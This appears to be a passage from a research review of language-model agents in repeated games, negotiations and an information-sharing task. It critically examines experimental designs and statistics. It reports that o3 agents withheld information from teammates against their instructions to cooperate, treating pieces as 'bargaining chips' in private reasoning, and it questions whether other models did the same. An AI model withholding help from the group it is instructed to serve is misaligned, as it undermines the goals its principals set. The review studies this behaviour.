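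It doesn't rule out a problem with bookkeeping, though, because 78 identical rounds are also easier to read than 78 mixed ones. An agent might overestimate how often its partner had defected in the real history, but it could hardly make that mistake when every old round shows cooperation. Adding an accurate summary would test this more directly. For example, the harness could add the line "Your partner cooperated in 61 of the last 80 rounds, including the last 12" and leave the real history in place. If cooperation rose, the agents had probably been misreading the record; otherwise, they were more likely reacting to defections they had counted correctly.

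Another test also counts against a simple failure to process the history. When Liu and colleagues removed the step in which agents wrote out their reasoning, cooperation generally became less sensitive to the length of the history. In the game where the gap was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, the model cooperated 7 per cent of the time with 80 rounds when it wrote out its reasoning and 100 per cent when it didn't. An agent that struggled to process its history should do better when it can write out its reasoning. But an agent that answers at once may cooperate out of habit and barely use the history, so its high cooperation rate doesn't show that it understood the history.

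Training reversed the decline in one model. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning from the public goods game, selected for looking ahead to long-term benefits. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation rate rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in that game and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which was not in the training data. The length of the history had not changed, so the training must have changed how the model responded to it. However, 98 per cent of the selected examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate, which would be a poor policy against a partner that kept defecting.

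### A one-line summary of the neighbours

Even a very short summary can change how much agents cooperate. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) placed 50 agents in a network, where each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an average of about four neighbours. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and the prompt assigned each agent a personality type. Before each choice against a neighbour, the agent read its history with that neighbour and a summary of the last round, which gave the percentages of all its neighbours that had cooperated and defected and their most common choice.

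When Qiu removed the summary of the neighbours' moves, the average cooperation rate fell from about 45 to about 25 per cent. In separate games between two agents, removing the history of their past moves made almost no difference (49.0 per cent with it and 49.3 per cent without).

Besides saving the agents some counting, the summary gave them their only information about the rest of their neighbourhood, since each prompt otherwise covered only one opponent. It also included the most common choice, which may have encouraged agents to conform. Qiu interprets the fall as a sign that cooperation depended on agents seeing a local consensus. To separate the effect of information from that of conformity, an experimenter could keep the percentages and remove the line about what most neighbours chose, or list each neighbour's move without totals.

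The history of past moves probably had little effect because the agents hardly used it. Agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76 per cent of the time and those with "thinking" personalities 22 per cent, and a clear difference remained without the history. An agent that acts out its assigned character whatever its partner does cannot benefit from a better record of its partner's moves. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model could remember, and it may not apply to larger models without assigned personalities.

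### Notes used for planning

An agent's private notes can help it plan as well as remember. Tessera and colleagues studied this in ALEM, where each agent has a scratchpad that it can write in on every turn and read later. Each agent earns its own rewards. Some joint tasks give no reward unless enough agents take part, while others offer a safe reward for working alone and a larger one for working together. An agent may therefore avoid joint work because it doubts that its teammates will join in, but it rarely gains by betraying them.

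The researchers removed the scratchpad at the hardest setting and measured the share of the available joint-task reward that each team earned. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 17.5 to 13.1 per cent, while its score on ordinary tasks barely changed (13.8 to 13.6 per cent). Gemma-4-31B earned about the same share of the joint-task reward with and without the scratchpad (8.8 and 8.6 per cent). Gemini's joint-task score with the scratchpad comes from ten games and could be anywhere from 13.5 to 21.5 per cent, so the size of its loss is uncertain.

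The two models may have differed because of what they wrote in their notes. In a sample of notes from all difficulty levels, 69 per cent of Gemini's contained an ordered plan, compared with 32 per cent of Gemma's. Some of Gemini's notes assigned actions to particular future turns, such as giving wood to a teammate on turn 11. Gemma's were mostly one-line reports of its position and condition, which the harness would include in the next prompt anyway. Without the scratchpad, Gemma therefore lost little information, while Gemini lost plans that it would have had to work out again. A summary written by the harness could easily replace Gemma's notes, but to replace Gemini's it would also have to include what the agent should do next.

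The agents' messages to one another mattered more than their notes. Without messages, Gemini's score on joint tasks fell to 5.3 per cent and Gemma's to 3.8 per cent. But removing messages fails the rules test, so these drops can't be attributed to bookkeeping.

Gemma's performance depended even more on information about the tasks. The normal prompt explains ALEM's rules for joint work and marks which nearby targets need more than one agent. When Gemma received only the rules of Craftax, the game on which ALEM is based, it earned 0.7 per cent of the reward for joint tasks instead of 8.8 per cent. An agent that doesn't know a rock needs two miners may strike it alone and move on, which could look to a teammate like a refusal to wait.

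## Oracles that tell a negotiator about the other side

A buyer would most like to know the lowest price the seller would accept. A state summary can't include that price, but an oracle can supply it because the experimenter's program sets both sides' limits. The result shows how the agent uses a fact it previously had to guess, but an improvement doesn't prove that the agent had been making mistakes, because the oracle gave it new information.

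Zhang and colleagues used oracles to find out why models that nearly always reach a deal still miss much of the available gain.

### The negotiations

An agent plays the buyer or the seller and bargains over a single price for up to ten rounds. Its counterpart is a script with a hidden type, made up of a reservation value, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). On each turn, a party can offer a price, accept the other side's last offer or quit. A language model, GPT-5.2, writes the script's messages, but only after the script has selected its move, so the wording never affects the script's prices.

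Thirteen models, all current in the first half of 2026 except GPT-4o-mini, each played the same 1,800 negotiations once. In 1,200 of them, some price suits both sides, and in half of those the counterpart is usually in more of a hurry. In the other 600, no price suits both. The counterpart follows one of six kinds of script, which differ in how strongly it reacts to the agent's recent offers and how much its messages reveal about its stance.

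The harness already does much of the calculation and bookkeeping described in earlier sections. Every prompt includes the agent's own limit, the decisions it is allowed to make, the last six rounds and the value of accepting the current offer. An agent that turns down a profitable offer has therefore been given the correct value of that offer.

### Why almost every model reaches a deal

The twelve newer models had similar deal rates (95.1 to 99.9 per cent where a deal was possible) but differed much more in the share of the gain they captured. (The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 93.4 per cent, but its table gives 95.1.) The table compares some of them with three simple scripts, each of which concedes a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

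| Negotiator | Deal rate, a price suits both | Share of the gain in those deals | Share of the gain, counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 54% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| Script conceding 30% | 99.9% | 39% | 39% |
| Script conceding 10% | 94.5% | 31% | 29% |
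| Script conceding 1% | 92.2% | 30% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |

A script that barely moves from its opening price still closed 92 per cent of the feasible deals, almost all of them by accepting the counterpart's offer. It could do so because the counterpart concedes even when the agent does not. When the counterpart has middling urgency and a neutral stance, and the agent has made no recent concession, each new offer moves 26 per cent of the remaining distance to the counterpart's limit. Suppose a seller with a limit of 50 opens at 80, and the buyer can pay up to 75. Leaving out the random variation, the seller's next offers are 72.2, 66.4, 62.2 and 59.0, and its tenth is 52.0. The buyer could accept the second offer, the first within its limit, and get 11 per cent of the gain, or wait for the tenth and get 92 per cent.

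Reaching a deal with this counterpart therefore takes little skill, and much of the difference between agents comes from when they settle. The three models that captured the largest shares of the gain (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7) also had the longest negotiations. Waiting is risky, though, because from the fifth round on the counterpart may walk away if the agent's current offer is beyond its limit. When prices span 100 points, an offer 10 points beyond the limit has an 18 per cent chance of ending the talks in round five and a 50 per cent chance in round ten.

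The deal rate also doesn't reflect changes in how well one model bargains. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 took 74 per cent of the gain when its counterpart was under more time pressure, but 69 per cent when Claude was. Its deal rate stayed above 99 per cent both times. Lei (2026) similarly warns in *PrefBench* that a seller of customised vehicles can close many deals and still price poorly when it can't see what buyers are willing to pay.

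When no deal was possible, Qwen3.6-Plus signed one bad deal in 600 negotiations, and the other models signed none. The counterpart never goes beyond its own limit, so an agent can sign a bad deal only by breaking the agent's own limit. An agent that respects its limit will pass this test even if it never notices that agreement is impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 quit at most 8 per cent of these negotiations, and the counterpart ended nearly all the rest by walking away.

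Zhang and colleagues also tested eleven of the models with more realistic prices, using 831 Amazon products from Xia and colleagues' collection. The ranking by share of the gain was much the same (a rank correlation of 0.90), but the weaker models generally did worse than before. GPT-4o-mini fell from 19 to 9 per cent and Kimi K2.6 from 60 to 50 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 69 to 71 per cent.

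### Three levels of information

To find out what the models were missing, the researchers varied how much an agent knew about the counterpart's type:

- With no oracle, the agent has to infer the type from the counterpart's prices and messages.
- With the posterior, the harness tells the agent each round how likely the different types are, given everything that has happened so far. A program calculates this with Bayes' rule.
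- With the true type, the agent knows the counterpart's actual reservation value, urgency and stance.

They compared all three with a reference policy, a program that plans its offers by working backwards from the last round. The gap between the unaided agent and this policy then splits into three parts. Let U be the average gain in each condition:

U(reference) − U(no oracle) = [U(posterior) − U(no oracle)] + [U(true type) − U(posterior)] + [U(reference) − U(true type)]

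The researchers call the three bracketed terms inference, uncertainty and control. Inference is the agent's gain when the program's beliefs replace its own. Uncertainty is its further gain from learning the other side's true type. Control is the remaining gap between the agent and the reference policy once the agent knows that type.

The terms always add up to the whole gap, because the intermediate results cancel out. Each one can still be negative. The inference term is negative if the agent does worse with the posterior than without it, and the control term is negative if an agent that knows the type beats the reference policy. (The sizes of the terms also depend on the order in which the agent receives the information.)

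### The decomposition on a small scale

A simpler game shows how this can happen. A buyer that can pay up to 75 makes one offer, which the seller accepts or refuses. The seller's limit is either 50 or 60, with equal probability. If the buyer doesn't know the limit, it should offer 60, which the seller will always accept, for a gain of 15. Offering 50 would gain 25, but only half the time, for an average of 12.5.

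Suppose a model plays too safely and offers 65.

| Buyer | Offer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no oracle | 65 | 10 |
| Model with the posterior | 65 | 10 |
| Model that knows the seller's limit | 51 or 61 | 19 |
| Reference policy, which doesn't know the limit | 60 | 15 |

The gap between the unaided model and the reference is 5 points. Inference accounts for none of it, uncertainty for 9 points (180 per cent), and control for −4 points (−80 per cent).

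Only 4 of the 9 points in the uncertainty term reflect failure by the model. The other 5 are the value of the information to anyone. A perfect bargainer that learned the seller's limit would offer exactly 50 or 60 and gain 20 on average, 5 more than the reference policy. The 4 points come from the information correcting most of the model's poor pricing, which lost it 5 points when it was uncertain and only 1 when it knew the limit.

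### What the models gained

Zhang and colleagues discuss the results for four models. The figures marked with an asterisk in the table follow from the others in their row, since each row adds up to 100 per cent.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31%* |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0%* |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8%* | 98% |

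These are percentages of gaps of very different sizes. Over all 1,800 negotiations, the reference policy gained 15.0 points on average, compared with 11.1 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10.0 for Grok 4.20 and 3.4 for GPT-4o-mini. If the percentages apply to these averages, the three models would have gained roughly the following:

| Model | No oracle | Posterior | True type | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
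| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 15.0 |

A range of prices that suits both sides exists in two-thirds of the negotiations and is typically about 24.6 points wide, so no agent could average much more than 16.4 points. By this estimate, Claude Opus 4.7 took nearly all of the available gain once it knew the counterpart's type.

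That is less impressive than it seems, because knowing the reservation value makes the game very easy. When the agent's offer is within the counterpart's limit, the counterpart accepts with probability

σ(6f + κ − 2(1 − √(k/10)) + h),

where σ is the S-shaped function from the start of this report. The term f is how much better the offer is than the counterpart's limit, as a share of the price range. The counterpart's urgency is κ, the round is k, and h is a correction for the agent's recent concessions or lack of them.

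Suppose a buyer knows that the seller's limit is 50 and offers exactly 50 in every round, so that f is 0. A neutral seller of medium urgency would accept with a probability of 30 per cent in the first round, rising to 62 per cent in the tenth. The chance that it would refuse all ten offers is about 0.1 per cent, and even for an aggressive seller of the most hostile kind it is only about 4 per cent. A buyer can therefore capture almost the entire gain by repeating one number, without any skill at persuasion or timing.

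### What the reference policy knows

What these percentages mean depends on whether the reference policy is given the counterpart's type. The appendix that defines the policy indicates that it isn't. The policy starts with the probabilities of the different types and updates them after each move, as the program behind the posterior does. Unlike the models, however, it is given the formulas that govern the counterpart's behaviour and which of the six kinds of script it faces. It is also given the labels behind the counterpart's messages, such as "negative" or "pressure", which a model has to infer from the wording.

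The caption of one results table instead calls the reference a "full-information oracle", which suggests that it knows the type, but its score fits the appendix better. An average of 15.0 points over all negotiations works out to 22.5 points over those where a deal was possible, or about 91 per cent of the typical gain. A policy that knew the reservation value could do better by repeatedly offering that value.

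This explains how a model that knows the type can beat the "oracle". Another possible reason is that the oracle's policy uses a limited grid of reservation values. The appendix puts these values 50 points apart, which would be extremely coarse for prices that span 100 points, but its estimate of about 300 types in total implies a finer grid. The researchers describe the policy as optimal only for their simulator and don't claim that it represents ideal human bargaining.

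A reference that doesn't know the type is more fairly compared with the model that has the posterior, because both then have similar information about the counterpart. The difference between them is the sum of the uncertainty and control terms, which is 82 per cent of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, 99 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 106 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. So even without learning the type, a better decision-maker could have obtained most of the gain that the strong models missed. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe decisions under unresolved uncertainty as the bottleneck for stronger agents. But some of the difference must come from the policy's knowledge of the counterpart's formulas, which the models could not have gained by being more careful.

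### Why the posterior helped so little

The harness gave the agents a summary of the posterior instead of the full list of probabilities. A buyer might learn that the seller's limit is probably about 54, with a 90 per cent chance of being between 48 and 61, that the seller's urgency is about 0.6, and that the seller has a 50 per cent chance of being neutral. The summary also included the entropy, which measures how much uncertainty remains.

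Even with this information, the buyer still has to choose an offer, weighing the extra gain from a lower price against the chance of a refusal, and decide how long to wait. More accurate probabilities won't help a model that can't turn them into a price. As the researchers point out, the small inference terms therefore don't show that the models had already worked out the type correctly.

The models' own estimates suggest that they hadn't. Each agent could report its beliefs about the counterpart as the talks went on. For all the newer models, the errors in these beliefs stayed level or grew over the ten rounds, even as the agents saw more evidence. More accurate beliefs didn't reliably go with larger gains either. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs and captured 60 per cent of the gain, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate and captured 64 per cent.

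The posterior also fails the content test, because the program computes it from the counterpart's formulas and the probability of each type, and the agent has neither. Any improvement would have reflected both better reasoning and new information about how the scripts behave.

Truthful information can even reduce an agent's gain. In each of two pairs of script types, both types follow the same rules on price, but one writes messages that reflect its stance and the other keeps a neutral tone. All 13 models captured less of the gain when the messages were informative. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5, and for nine models it was larger than chance would explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models conceded too much to friendly counterparts and reacted badly to pressure. An agent that responds to a friendly tone with a better price could be misjudging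 the counterpart or simply be inclined to reciprocate.

### Disposition in the two extreme cases

The results with the true type are evidence about disposition as well as skill. Claude Opus 4.7 settled for about two-thirds of the possible gain when it had to guess the counterpart's limit. If it had done so because it preferred fair deals, it would have used the true limit to find the midpoint and averaged about 8 points. Instead, it appears to have taken almost the whole gain when it knew the limit. Doubt about how far it could push better explains its earlier concessions.

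By contrast, GPT-4o-mini hardly improved when it knew its counterpart's type. Without an oracle, it failed to reach a deal in 574 of the 1,200 negotiations where one was possible, every time because it quit. It also quit all 600 negotiations where no deal was possible, so its perfect record there partly reflects a general tendency to quit.

A lack of information or arithmetic can't explain much of the failure, because knowing the counterpart's limit gave the agent a simple way to make nearly every deal, and the harness was already calculating the value of each offer. But the model may not have understood that it could use the limit as its own offer, or that it could refuse an offer without ending the talks. In a transcript, either misunderstanding could easily look like unwillingness to make a deal. The control term includes both misunderstandings, along with any real preference for walking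 away.

### Bargaining well and cooperating

All these results measure how much one side gained. In a negotiation over a single price, every deal between the two sides' limits creates the same total gain, and the price only divides it. An agent that captures 52 per cent has split the gain almost equally, yet by this measure it is among the weakest of the newer models. The researchers gave each agent a limit it must not break but did not otherwise specify how it should bargain. A model that aimed for equal splits would therefore show a large control term even if it carried out that strategy perfectly.

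The counterpart's rules also penalise one form of cooperation. When the agent makes larger concessions, scripts of every stance make smaller ones. Quick concessions make neutral and aggressive scripts less willing to accept a given price. If two agents rewarded each other's concessions, the same behaviour could lead to an early agreement that suits both.

A high score against the script doesn't show how two such agents would do together. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 70 per cent of the gain in the deals it closed, but two copies of it can't both take 70 per cent of the same deal. They might settle near the middle, or each might hold out for the share it usually gets until the rounds run out.

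## Automating one side of an exchange

Zhang and colleagues' negotiators each played against a script. Yadav and colleagues instead had ten copies of a model interact with one another, and automated half of each exchange. In some runs the harness requested information on every agent's behalf, and in others it answered every request. Yadav and colleagues concluded that several of their eight models, all released in 2025, could do the task but withheld information from one another. The evidence is fairly strong for o3 and weak for o3-mini.

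### A game in which sharing is free

The agents play employees of one company. The harness divides 100 pieces of information among them, such as "Q4 sales data" or "Department 3 budget", and gives each agent two tasks. Each task needs four particular pieces. An agent that holds all four can submit the task, which earns $10,000, and then gets a new one. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as often as it likes, and a public directory shows who holds what. The sender of a piece keeps a copy. (An agent may also falsify the value of a piece it sends, which halves what the recipient's task earns.)

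An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so sending a piece does not change its own revenue. A purely selfish agent would therefore have no direct reason to send a piece or to withhold it, while an agent that followed its instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue would send whatever the others needed. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the instruction-utility gap.

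The scripted policy asks for every missing piece, sends every piece that others request and submits each task as soon as it has the pieces. An agent asks in one round, submits its two tasks in the next and starts on two new ones in the round after that. Twenty rounds allow ten of these two-round cycles, so ten agents would finish 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The measured average is 204, because pieces spread as the game goes on and an agent sometimes already holds everything a new task needs.

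Agents that wait for requests can finish at most 204 tasks, which the researchers treat as the ceiling. They could finish more by sending pieces unasked. Sending is free and unlimited, so every agent could send all its pieces to everybody in the first round. From the second round on, all ten could submit both their tasks every round, for a total of 10 × 2 × 19 = 380. The harness allowed unrequested sends, and some models made a few, but the prompt describes sending as something to do for "an agent who requested it". Even a model that matched the script therefore missed much of the possible revenue.

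### Asking for the agents, or answering for them

In the Auto-Request runs, the harness asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, and the agents decided what to send and submitted their own tasks. In the Auto-Fulfill runs, the agents made the requests and submitted their tasks, and the harness answered every request truthfully. The table gives each group's output as a percentage of the scripted policy's 204 tasks.

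| Model | Baseline | Auto-Request | Auto-Fulfill |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |

Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall under Auto-Request to agents failing to cooperate, by withholding, delaying or falsifying pieces, and any shortfall under Auto-Fulfill to agents not asking and submitting competently. On this reading, failure to cooperate is the main problem for o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperate well but don't always ask for everything they need, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini have both problems.

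Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case. Its output nearly tripled when the harness made requests for its agents, but fell slightly, possibly by chance, when the harness answered requests for them. Its agents were willing to send pieces but weren't asking for the ones they needed.

With Auto-Fulfill, o3's agents finished 95 per cent of the scripted total, so they must have been able to read the directory, ask the right colleagues and submit in the right format. A general lack of those skills can't explain why o3 managed only 17 per cent without help.

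Auto-Request is harder to interpret, because sending takes skill too. To send a piece, the agent has to copy the recipient's name, the piece's exact name and its value into a structured record, and work out which requests are still open. The harness does all this under Auto-Fulfill and the agent does it under Auto-Request, so neither condition tests whether an agent that wants to send a piece can do so. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses a finer breakdown, separately measuring what agents communicate, how they use what they receive and how the team performs.

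The researchers also found that baseline output was almost unrelated to the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers (r = 0.16). They base their claim that capability doesn't predict cooperation on this result, but eight models are too few to establish it. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Output also depends on competence, so even a precise estimate wouldn't show how capability relates to willingness to cooperate.

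### What the agents wrote in private

Agents had to include private thoughts in every reply, explaining their strategy for the turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts, from 45 runs, for key phrases. They counted a thought as "hard defection" if it mentioned withholding, leverage, a bargaining position or putting the agent's own tasks first. They left out milder phrases such as "wait for", which might just refer to a pending request. Separately, they counted market terms such as "trade".

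| Model | Thoughts with hard defection | Market terms per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.3% | 1.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0.9 |

One o3 agent wrote that "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents tended to plan to answer requests first. The researchers conclude that the models they class as limited by cooperation withheld information deliberately rather than through misunderstanding, though they acknowledge that a model's reasoning may only rationalise its choice.

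The conclusion fits o3 and, to a lesser degree, GPT-5-mini. It doesn't fit o3-mini, whose thoughts contained this language no more often than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shared readily. Nor did o3-mini hide its bargaining behind good results. The o3-mini runs in this analysis averaged only 27 tasks, compared with 103 at baseline, so the model did badly while writing almost nothing about withholding. (The analysis evidently doesn't use the baseline runs for every model, because DeepSeek-R1's averaged 156 tasks instead of 94.)

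The search could also inflate o3's figure because it counts every use of the word "leverage", including harmless ones such as "I can leverage my sales data". The published examples show real bargaining, but the researchers don't report how many of the 373 matches in o3's thoughts do.

Some of the bargaining may rest on a mistake about the rules. In another thought, o3 wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." An agent keeps any piece it sends, but the example prompt in the paper's appendix doesn't include this rule, and its description of the send command as a way to "transfer" information suggests that the piece changes hands. An agent that sends a piece can discover the mistake when the piece stays on its list, but an agent that withholds has less chance to find out. The "bargaining chip" may involve another misreading, since every task earns the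 same amount regardless of the values of its pieces.

In games of 10 rounds, o3's agents finished 15 tasks on average, compared with 80 in games of 30 rounds, so the later rounds appear to have been more productive. The agents may have gradually learned that they lose nothing by sharing, or they may just have needed to ask for fewer pieces as the pieces spread. The estimates are also very imprecise.

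Yadav and colleagues describe the market language as spontaneous, in an environment without any financial framing. But the prompt displays every agent's revenue in dollars, and the example prompt shows agents offering one another trades. Once one copy proposes a trade, the others read it and may reply in similar language. Other models saw the same dollar figures and rarely wrote about bargaining, so the language does reflect something about o3. That may be a readiness to haggle in a businesslike setting rather than a general reluctance to share.

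### Why o3-mini did worse when the harness asked

Automating requests cut o3-mini's output by two-thirds and GPT-5-mini's by half. If o3-mini's agents had simply been unwilling to share, their output should have stayed roughly the same. Removing a burden shouldn't lower output unless something else changes too, and the paper's detailed results give some clues about what changed. The table shows three models at baseline and under Auto-Request. The response rate is the number of truthful sends as a percentage of requests, and unrequested sends can push it above 100. The message totals are rough because they multiply two averages.

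| | o3-mini | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 103 → 35 | 79 → 38 | 161 → 202 |
| Messages per task | 4.4 → 23.3 | 10.6 → 21.5 | 3.1 → 3.1 |
| Messages in total | 450 → 820 | 830 → 820 | 500 → 630 |
| Response rate | 94.6% → 76.5% | 45.4% → 65.0% | 108.1% → 95.9% |

o3-mini's agents had far more messages to deal with under Auto-Request, and may have lost track of them. But some of the increase must be a result of the failure, because the harness repeats its unanswered requests every round. GPT-5-mini's total hardly changed, so the number of messages can't explain its fall.

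A model can also handle many messages if it can still see all of them. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) had gpt-5.6-terra, a much newer model, arrange up to 20 meetings at once. When its memory was too small to keep the oldest messages, 97 per cent of its proposals at 20 meetings repeated times that somebody had already rejected. With the full history, the figure was about 11 per cent, almost as good as when the harness retrieved only the relevant conversation. An earlier gap between full history and retrieval disappeared after Sreedhar and colleagues corrected the instructions, so unclear instructions can produce what looks like overload. The older, weaker o3-mini may have coped less well.

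Automating the requests also removes some of the trading between agents. In the example prompt, agents often pair a request with an offer, such as one department's budget in return for sales figures. Under Auto-Request, an agent no longer has to ask for information, so it has less reason to offer any. A model that shares mainly as part of a trade would then share less. That drop would reflect a disposition other than refusing to help, and it would matter little where agents make their own requests.

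Both explanations assume that o3-mini's agents left many requests unanswered, and a response rate of 76.5 per cent seems too high for that. Suppose agents answer each request with probability p, independently of the others, and the harness asks again the next round for whatever is missing. An agent starts with about a tenth of the pieces. After k rounds of requests, the chance that it holds all four pieces for a task is

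(1 − 0.9(1 − p)ᵏ)⁴.

With p = 0.765, a task waits 1.86 rounds on average for its pieces, and the agent starts the next task one round later. The ten agents have 20 tasks open at any time, so over 20 rounds they would finish about 20 × 20/2.86, or 140 tasks. The table gives the same estimate for other models.

| Model | Response rate under Auto-Request | Tasks expected if refusals are random | Tasks finished |
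|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 180 | 185 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.8% | 180 | 176 |
| o3-mini | 76.5% | 140 | 35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 118 | 38 |
| o3 | 61.7% | 112 | 31 |

The estimate is close for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the three models the researchers class as uncooperative, it is three to four times too high. This may be because their agents left the same requests unanswered round after round. A single missing piece blocks a task indefinitely, and an agent with two blocked tasks can do nothing more. If o3-mini's agents had never sent 23.5 per cent of the pieces that others asked for, the group would have finished only about 13 tasks. Repeatedly leaving the same requests unanswered could be deliberate, but agents would also do this if they overlooked old requests or wrongly believed they had already answered them.

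The response rate is also hard to trust. It can fall well below 100 per cent without any withholding, perhaps because an agent that asks two holders for the same piece needs only one reply. GPT-5-mini's rate was only 74 per cent under Auto-Fulfill, when the harness answered every request, and the scripted policy, which never refuses, scored 85 per cent in games with 20 agents. Another table in the appendix gives o3-mini's baseline rate as 70.5 per cent instead of 94.6, for runs with the same output. If 70.5 is the comparable figure, o3-mini's agents answered a slightly larger share of requests under Auto-Request than at baseline.

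The evidence doesn't justify calling o3-mini unwilling. A more direct test would place one o3-mini agent among nine scripted agents that always share. The other agents' mistakes could no longer stall the group, and the researchers could record which requests o3-mini left unanswered. They could then vary how many requests it receives and whether each comes with an offer, to separate the effects of overload from those of losing reciprocity.

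### Matching remedies to failures

Yadav and colleagues presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In their summary for the conference, they write that step-by-step instructions help models that struggle to act, while a small reward helps models that hold back. The reward was $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of what a task earns. They also tried hiding the revenue board, the public system messages and each agent's record of its earlier thoughts from the agents. The table gives the number of tasks finished.

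| Model | Baseline | Three-step protocol | Sharing bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

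Even with the bonus, o3 reached only about half the scripted total. Automatic answers had added 194 tasks, and the bonus added about two-fifths as many. If o3's agents had withheld pieces only because they gained nothing by sending them, the bonus should have raised the total more.

The bonus also seems to have changed more than o3's willingness to send. Its response rate rose only from 60 to 69 per cent, while its score for submitting tasks once it held all the pieces rose from 45 to 77 per cent. Submitting a task pays the agent that does it, so selfishness can't explain why agents would delay. Perhaps they stopped spending their turns on haggling. (The score can't be a simple share of tasks, although the paper defines it that way. GPT-4.1-mini scored 11 per cent with 12 finished tasks, which would mean that nearly 100 others were ready and unsubmitted, but ten agents never have more than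 20 open tasks. The score may count a task again for every round that it waits.)

A gain from the bonus doesn't prove that the agents are selfish either. If the bonuses count towards the system's revenue, each send adds $1,000 to the total that every agent is supposed to maximise. An agent that wanted to help the group but hadn't seen why sending mattered would then also respond to the bonus.

GPT-5-mini fits the scheme worst because it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Yadav and colleagues cite it as a model limited by competence when they discuss the protocol, but as one with cooperation problems when they discuss the bonus. Its agents already asked and submitted well under Auto-Fulfill, which makes it more likely that the protocol helped by ordering them to share. If so, telling the agents what cooperation required worked at least as well as offering the bonus. They may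 have been able and willing to share already, without realising that "cooperate" meant answering every request.

The three remedies gave o3-mini similar gains, and the differences are within the margin of error, so they do not show what its main problem is. Limited visibility combines three changes, which makes its effects hard to attribute to any one of them. It raised GPT-4.1-mini's output from 12 tasks to 25, possibly because the prompt became shorter or because the agents no longer read their own mistaken thoughts. The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 did worse because it relied on public signals of progress, but the drop could be due to chance.

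Testing the protocol one line at a time would be more informative. A gain from "request what you need" or "submit at once" would point to a lack of competence, while a gain from "send what others request" could mean that the agent had been reluctant or had misunderstood its job. An even simpler test would be to add the sentence "You keep a copy of everything you send", which gives no order and offers no payment. If that sentence raised o3's output as much as the bonus did, a misunderstanding of the rules would explain much of its withholding better than unwillingness to cooperate.

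## What a failure that survives the help can show

Suppose an experimenter helps the buyer with arithmetic by giving it a table of its own totals, and the buyer still refuses every reasonable offer. Concluding from this that the buyer didn't want a deal requires several unstated assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could be false | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacked no other ability | It adds correctly but can't plan ahead or predict its partner | A version of the game in which both sides want the same thing |
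| The agent used the help | It never opened the calculator, or it misread the table | A log of each use, and questions about what the help contained |
| The help changed nothing else | The table drew the agent's attention to its own score | An irrelevant tool, or unrelated text of the same length |
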